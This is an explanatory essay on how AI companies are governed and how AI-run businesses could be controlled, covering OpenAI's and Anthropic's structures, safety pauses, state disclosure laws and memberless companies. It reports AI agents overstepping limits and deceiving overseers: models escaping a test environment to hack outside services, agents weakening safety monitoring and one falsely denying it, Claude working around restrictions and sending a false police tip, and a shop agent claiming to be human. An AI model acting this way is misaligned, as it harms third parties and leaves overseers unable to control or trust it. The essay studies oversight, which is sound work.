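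The law allows such a delay but hardly ever requires it. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and don't make a decision that no sensible person would approve, so the same board could instead release the model at once. Only shareholders, and not people harmed by the model, can sue over how the directors struck the balance. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $83 Anthropic charged for its shares in November 2026, $2 million worth is about 24,100 shares. Even if shareholders won, directors without a conflict would normally pay no damages, because the statute does not treat a failure to balance as bad faith unless the charter provides for it.

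### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015. When it needed investors' money in 2019, it created a commercial subsidiary controlled by the non-profit's board. The directors were responsible for the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and investors such as Microsoft could not vote for them.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

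The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. But most of the staff had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and the board could not run the company without them. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a high price, so they would have lost a lot of money if the company had collapsed.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume, because an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The directors also explained very little in public, and staff might have reacted differently to evidence that a model was dangerous. Software did not cause the failure either, since the partners of a law firm could also defeat its managers by leaving together.

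### OpenAI after October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to be satisfied with the change because they supervise charities, and they set conditions on it.

Under California's memorandum with OpenAI, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced a condition that the company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. At least on paper, this replaces the three-way balance required by ordinary public benefit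 corporation law with a single test that public officials can enforce.

The committee's members are independent of management to varying degrees. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the company's board. But many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board, and the foundation's 26% stake grows in value with the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", although she thought the settlement offered stronger protection than earlier proposals.

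Stokel-Walker reports that Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model, after an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. An approved release then goes ahead unless the committee intervenes, as a price does under auto-accept. Committee members who hear about a problem late, or only from the managers who want to release the model, will have little basis for intervening.

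### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to consist of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It elects four of the seven directors through a single special share. The share pays no dividends, and its power does not expire.

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the company's S-1, so they influence it mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. The company must also notify them before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong.

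The trust can lose its majority on the board when one of its seats is vacant. One of the four directors it had chosen resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still vacant in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least five months, the trust's directors could not outvote him if the other two sided with him. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by filling the seat.

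The nominating committee of Anthropic's board can also refuse to approve one "designated" director among the trust's four, or that director's removal without cause, and put the matter to an employee vote, 凤凰网 reports. Most listed companies must keep such a committee independent of management. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power makes it a "controlled company", and that the company has put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust is therefore sure of three seats, the founders normally control three, and employees could decide the seventh. Anthropic has given its staff a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's staff overturned a board decision in 2023 by threatening to leave.

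In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Of its four current trustees, one runs a global health charity, one runs a national security think tank, one led the Federal Reserve, and one studies astrophysics. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Drug companies know a lot about testing dangerous products, and these people may be good at asking hard questions, but they depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them what a model can do.

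### The founders' share and the public offering

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve special voting rights for its seven co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The founders now jointly hold one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including electing the three directors the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders if most of the founders cannot agree, and that the share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

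Zuckerberg can replace any of Meta's directors, but Anthropic's founders cannot replace the trust's directors. The founders keep their votes even if they sell or give away nearly all their other shares. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth some $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80%. The remaining $4 billion or so would still give a founder a strong interest in the share price.

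Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the offering closed the next day. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion. Seven suppliers and partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26 billion of shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them. Public shareholders can vote, but their votes can rarely decide the outcome.

It is harder to establish who could abolish the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. But under the charter of early October 2026, converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required both the trust's agreement and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. loops infers that any provision for bypassing the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.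 Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, also reported that the trust operated under undisclosed rules. If the founders' 50.1% counts in such a vote, nobody could assemble a supermajority without them.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Nobody at OpenAI had chosen these targets. Assessing the company's governance therefore requires knowing how quickly people noticed and whether they could stop the models.

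OpenAI gives its account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its own framework. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

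OpenAI used to concentrate its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which a model used tools. It then extended the monitoring to all such runs with its more capable models, and estimated that this would add about 20% to the computing power those runs used. Software now looks for signs of trouble and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding any. If the alert is among the most serious, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the work.

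The announcement uses "we" throughout and mentions neither the board nor the Safety and Security Committee. They may have been involved privately, but the procedure it describes leaves the decision on an urgent pause to staff, which makes sense because a committee of part-time directors could not meet within half an hour. The committee's published powers also refer explicitly to stopping a release, and the July incident happened before any release.

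OpenAI paused work again from 20 September to 1 October, this time both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described the pause and the resulting changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Frontier training now has no live internet access. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and staff must complete a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company also requires safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for the next step.

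OpenAI's halt system addresses a weakness seen at Knight Capital, which had no procedure for switching off its router. But if the time limits announced in August still apply, people may take up to an hour to decide whether to order a halt, which then takes 35 seconds to carry out. A faster switch won't help much unless someone is willing to use it when the alarm is uncertain and a mistaken halt would interrupt expensive research.

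### How long disclosure took

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, according to Fortune. On 20 October it described two more recent cases, ABC News reported. Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

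On 9 October, Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, a version of Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

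| Event | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June | The government learned in September |
| Most of the 19 cases that OpenAI published | May or June | By 16 October |
| Claude sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | About two months later |
| OpenAI concluded that Astra might be critically capable of hacking | 7 August | 18 August |

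Australia's prime minister called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable", and the Philadelphia police called their wait "unacceptable". Part of the delay was in noticing the incidents. If a company does not know what its agent did, it cannot tell anyone, and its board cannot ask about it. However, few companies publish embarrassing incidents that did little damage. OpenAI and Anthropic did, which makes the record look worse than if they had said nothing.

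Anthropic's trustees could not have ordered the suspension, since they have no authority over daily management. They could have asked the directors about it, or replaced a director who took no interest. Those steps take months to have an effect, and managers acted first.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives outsiders some information without relying on companies' goodwill. According to the website TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

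OpenAI responded in May with its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which describes how its practices meet the Californian law and a European code. The framework applies to released models and, in some cases, to models that only staff use, if the risk is that a model will evade human oversight. Covering internal models matters because much of the trouble in 2026 occurred inside the companies. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, incident reports can come from staff, users or automated monitoring, and the company reviews the framework at least once a year.

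New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act requires large developers to publish frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Illinois requires yearly audits starting in 2028.

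Fifteen days or 72 hours would be a great improvement on the months in the table, but most of the events listed there would probably not qualify. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, but it covers model theft and loss of control only if they cause death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The agent that weakened OpenAI's monitoring and then denied it comes closest to qualifying. A false police tip would not count, even though a small failure of that kind could be an early sign of a larger one.

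The laws may have more effect through boards. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so skipping a promised safety test, formerly a business risk, can now break the law. Directors have a duty to watch for such breaches, and a board report showing that managers skipped the test is a much clearer red flag than a general warning that AI is dangerous. As with public statements about privacy, a company can reduce this legal risk by promising less.

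### Whether the structures hold

OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence that these companies can put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI said that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, and it kept its largest training run on hold while competitors continued. Ordinary shareholders could not have replaced OpenAI's directors in protest, and Anthropic's ordinary shareholders cannot replace its directors now, which helps managers who want to be careful.

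But protecting careful managers is much easier than restraining careless ones. Neither company has announced that its board, committee or trust overruled management on safety in 2026. Executives may hold back because they expect a refusal, in which case the power to overrule them works without being used. OpenAI also had other reasons to pause. Its models had just attacked outside companies, and an ordinary board worried about lawsuits might have wanted a pause too.

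Investors can exert pressure without votes. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion of future leases for computing power and infrastructure, more than six years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Mowshowitz, who counts its computing commitments more broadly, puts them at about $800 billion. Anthropic can afford these sums only if its revenue keeps growing quickly, which depends on releasing better models. A new director chosen by the trust could vote against a release but could not cancel the leases.

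Choosing different directors cannot solve the problem that competition creates. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow its development unless the whole industry does. Someone who cares only about humanity could sincerely hold this view, because a less careful developer may take the lead if a more careful one stops. A trustee with no shares might therefore approve the same release as a shareholder. The argument has some force, but every developer can make it about the others, and a board that fully accepts it will never have a reason to stop alone.

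Laws that apply to every large developer avoid this difficulty, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require companies to publish and report, not to slow down. Outsiders also cannot tell from these laws whether a safety committee has real influence. Companies could show this by disclosing, for each major release or pause, whether the committee knew about it beforehand, what it recommended and whether management agreed.

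## Companies with no human decision-maker

OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's trustees may struggle to overrule managers, but a court can still summon them. The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that American law already allows a company with no people in it. Imagining such a company helps show which governance tools depend on a person inside the firm.

### Bayern's four steps

Bayern's method uses a *limited liability company* (LLC), a flexible American form of company. Its owners, called members, write most of its internal rules themselves in a private contract, the operating agreement. Suppose the owner of the hardware chain wants to hand its online shop over to the program that already sets prices and orders stock. Following the steps in Bayern (2019), *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, she would:

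1. form an LLC with herself as the only member;
2. adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the program's output specifies;
3. transfer the program, its servers and the website to the company;
4. leave, so that the company has no members.

The company could still own drills, sign contracts and sue. The program would control a legal person without being one, and nobody inside the company could overrule it. The program would not need to be especially intelligent, but it would need some way to respond to lawsuits, because a company that ignores a claim loses by default. The owner could hire a lawyer on retainer for this before she left.

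### Would the courts accept it?

The fourth step is the most disputed. According to Bayern, the lawyer Matt Scherer objects that New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so a company without members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that the same statute describes situations in which an LLC survives without members. Under a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Even dissolution only starts the winding up, which can take years.

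Bayern is persuasive about the wording of the statutes. But lawmakers who allowed LLCs without members were thinking of "shelf" companies, which lawyers set up in advance and keep until a client needs one. A judge could reasonably decide that the lawmakers never meant to let a program run a business forever.

Scherer also expects courts to reject the result as absurd. Bayern answers that a dispute would reach court only after the company had done a lot of business. If a robot's company had bought a house for $350,000 that was now worth $390,000, a judge who declared the company invalid would have to decide who got the house. This example favours Bayern because nobody has been hurt. A judge would have a much stronger motive to intervene if the company had injured someone and could not pay.

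If courts required an LLC to have members, two LLCs could each become the other's only member. Or the founder could appoint 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 to always vote no.

### Competition for registrations

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, agrees that such companies are possible but considers them dangerous. Delaware requires directors to be human, but it lets a company's charter replace the board with something else. LoPucki used this exception to register BA 230 Corporation, whose charter puts an LLC in charge instead of a board. Delaware accepted the charter and a yearly tax report that named no director, and still listed the company as in good standing in August 2017. A registrar's acceptance is weaker evidence that the structure is legal than a court ruling would be.

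Bayern says legislatures could easily close the gap by amending their LLC laws. LoPucki doubts it, because states compete for registration fees and founders can register a company in one place and do business in another. Courts generally apply the law of the place of registration to a company's internal governance (the *internal affairs doctrine*), so one permissive state could be enough to keep the gap open. A program could also copy itself into new companies. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90% chance of banning such companies. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will not ban them is still 65%.

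Governments also often don't know who controls a company. LoPucki cites an experiment in which researchers asked 3,773 firms in 181 countries to set up anonymous companies, and 22% of the firms required no identity documents. He thought a bill requiring American companies to disclose their owners was unlikely to pass. Congress later passed such a law, but companies formed in the United States are now exempt from it (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026).

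LoPucki exaggerates when he calls regulation virtually impossible. The internal affairs doctrine covers how a company governs itself, not whether it may open a shop, hold a bank account or employ people. California cannot choose a Delaware company's managers, but it could probably require any business seeking a local licence to name a person who can shut it down.

### Which tools would still work

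Suppose the program orders drills with faulty batteries, and one starts a fire that does $3 million of damage. The company has $200,000. The table compares this company with an ordinary one whose full board approves whatever the program proposes.

| Tool | Company with no people | Company with a passive board |
|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty | No person owes it, and no shareholder can sue | Directors owe it, but shareholders must prove bad faith |
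| Certification | No executive can sign | An executive signs what the program reports |
| Internal controls | Automatic limits work, but nobody reviews them | Automatic limits work, and managers can review them |
| Audit | An auditor can inspect the records, but only the program can respond | Managers respond, perhaps with text the program wrote |
| Liability | The company pays $200,000 and the victims bear the rest | The company pays what it has, and a careless manager may also be liable |

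Fiduciary duty and certification do not legally constrain the company with no people. If another company manages it, as in LoPucki's test, that company may owe duties, but the same program can control both. The victims could sue the founder for releasing an unsafe program, though LoPucki describes how she could set up the business through another company and then dissolve that other company. The state can dissolve the drill company and seize its assets, but it cannot threaten anyone inside with prison.

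In the company with a passive board, the tools still apply in law but may fail in practice. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that directors already use AI to get through board papers and to draft challenging questions for meetings. If AI also wrote the papers, the minutes could record a searching discussion even though no director had formed a view. The directors would then fail the test that also applies to a manager who approves rents, because removing them would change no decision.

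The passive board can stop the program but doesn't know when to. In the company with no people, an outsider who discovers the faulty batteries may know exactly what is wrong but have nobody to tell. The passive board is the more realistic danger because creating one requires nothing legally unusual.

### Project Vend

The best-documented trials of AI-run businesses are small shops. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, had a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and dealt with customers. According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, it was to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

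Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money, that staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and that it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, expanded to New York and London, and gave Claudius better tools, including a display of what each item had cost. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering customers.

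Anthropic also added an AI "chief executive", Seymour Cash, to supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved about eight times as many requests for leniency towards customers as it refused. In one message, Cash reported sales of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and got the difference wrong by $63.55. Anthropic says that Cash and Claudius were the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Any company that plans to have one AI system supervise another could have the same problem, although a single office shop is not enough evidence to judge how common it is.

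People rescued the business several times:

- Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts.
- Claudius offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage and without any authority to hire.
- After a dubious vote on what to call the chief executive, Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir had won the job itself. The project's overseers had to take control back.

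Claudius also had no way to make payments, so a person had to approve every purchase. In Bayern's company, nobody could have reversed Mihir's election.

Outsiders exploited the system more than Anthropic's staff did. Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated a version of it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Andon Market

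In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco managed by an AI called Luna, which also runs on Claude. The company gave Luna $100,000, which the agent used to arrange a lease, bargain with suppliers and hire staff, according to the podcast *World's first AI store manager*.

In August Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the shop's lateness policy but forgot it until someone reminded it, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna made the recommendation after repeated warnings, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Under the definition used for delegated decisions, this was advice. Luna's main weakness here was that it did not act until someone prompted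 it, which a spending cap would not detect.

By September the shop was losing money and had few customers, though Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the staff were content. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, Barmann (2026) sees no purpose in the shop except marketing for Andon Labs. If so, the owners may not mind the losses.

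These trials show that an AI agent can handle much of the daily work of a small business. People owned the business and could step in at any time, so the trials don't test Bayern's company. Project Vend also used models from 2025, so it is a poor guide to how often newer models would need human help.

### A required human officer

A law could require every company to have a human officer with the power to stop its software. Making the officer personally liable would give them a reason to use that power. Britain's Senior Managers regime tries to create a similar incentive. The officer would still need alerts and automatic limits to learn of problems in time.

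The obvious way to evade such a law is to hire a nominee, someone paid to lend their name. A nominee who has promised never to interfere has no more control than Bayern's 1,000 strangers. The law would therefore have to void such promises and require the officer to show, perhaps once a year, that the stop button works.

### Compulsory capital or insurance

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for some robots, similar to car insurance. Lawmakers could also require companies to hold a minimum amount of capital. If the drill company had to keep $1 million in reserve, the victims of the fire would receive a third of their losses instead of a fifteenth. Insurance cover of $3 million would pay them in full.

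Capital alone compensates victims but may not deter anyone, because nobody becomes poorer when a company without owners pays them. Insurance gives the staff of an outside firm a reason to inspect the program. If the law bans trading without insurance, the insurer can also stop the business by withdrawing cover. But the insurer may learn little between inspections, and some insurers are already trying to exclude AI.

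### Registration and the A-corp

Arbel and colleagues start from the problem of identifying which AI agent did something. In their example, an assistant makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection and brings in other companies' agents to help. Three months later the FBI arrives because the agents have been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision.

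One proposal is the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run but identifiable people own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key that authorises the company's actions, and could give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. A public register would list the owners and let a bank check an agent's permissions within milliseconds. Anything done with a valid permission would count as the company's act, so the company could not blame a rogue agent.

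Registration would restore the bank's knowledge in time for it to block a payment that exceeds an agent's limit, but the bank still would not know whether a permitted payment was sensible. Arbel and colleagues think registration must eventually be compulsory for agents that deal with the public, and that businesses should have to check it. Voluntary checks would not help a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, who had no chance to ask for credentials, and a money launderer would choose not to make them.

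The owners of an A-corp would normally lose no more than their stake, but courts could make them pay more in some cases, for instance if they had left the company with too little capital. These possible losses give owners some reason to supervise the company. Unlike the founder of Bayern's company, they could still close it down.

The proposal also aims to deter the AI agents themselves. Agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so Arbel and colleagues expect them to guard the company's assets, avoid lawsuits and share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear.

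Project Vend gives some reason for doubt, since Claudius sold goods at a loss despite the warning about bankruptcy. More capable agents may respond better. But a company that disappears after a fire leaves its victims unpaid, and competition favours companies that make money, including those that break the law without being caught. LoPucki is more pessimistic and argues that the law can deter a program only from particular ways of pursuing its goals, not from the goals themselves. Deterring particular methods would still be useful, because most fines and damages are meant to change how companies make money.

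| Remedy | Knowledge | In time | Power to stop | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human officer | Only with good reports | Only with fast alerts | Yes | Yes, if personally liable |
| Minimum capital | No | No | No | Only if owners or the program respond to losses |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer learns from inspections | Mostly before cover starts | Yes, by withdrawing cover | Yes, for the insurer |
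| Registration | Yes, about who owns the agent and what it may do | Yes, for actions outside its permissions | Only if others must refuse unregistered agents | Little |
| A-corp | Yes, through the register and signed records | Yes, for actions outside its permissions | Yes, for the owners | Partly for owners, untested for AI agents |

If a state required a human officer or minimum capital only of companies registered there, founders could register elsewhere. A rule that applied to everyone who sells drills in the state would cover the drill company wherever it was registered.
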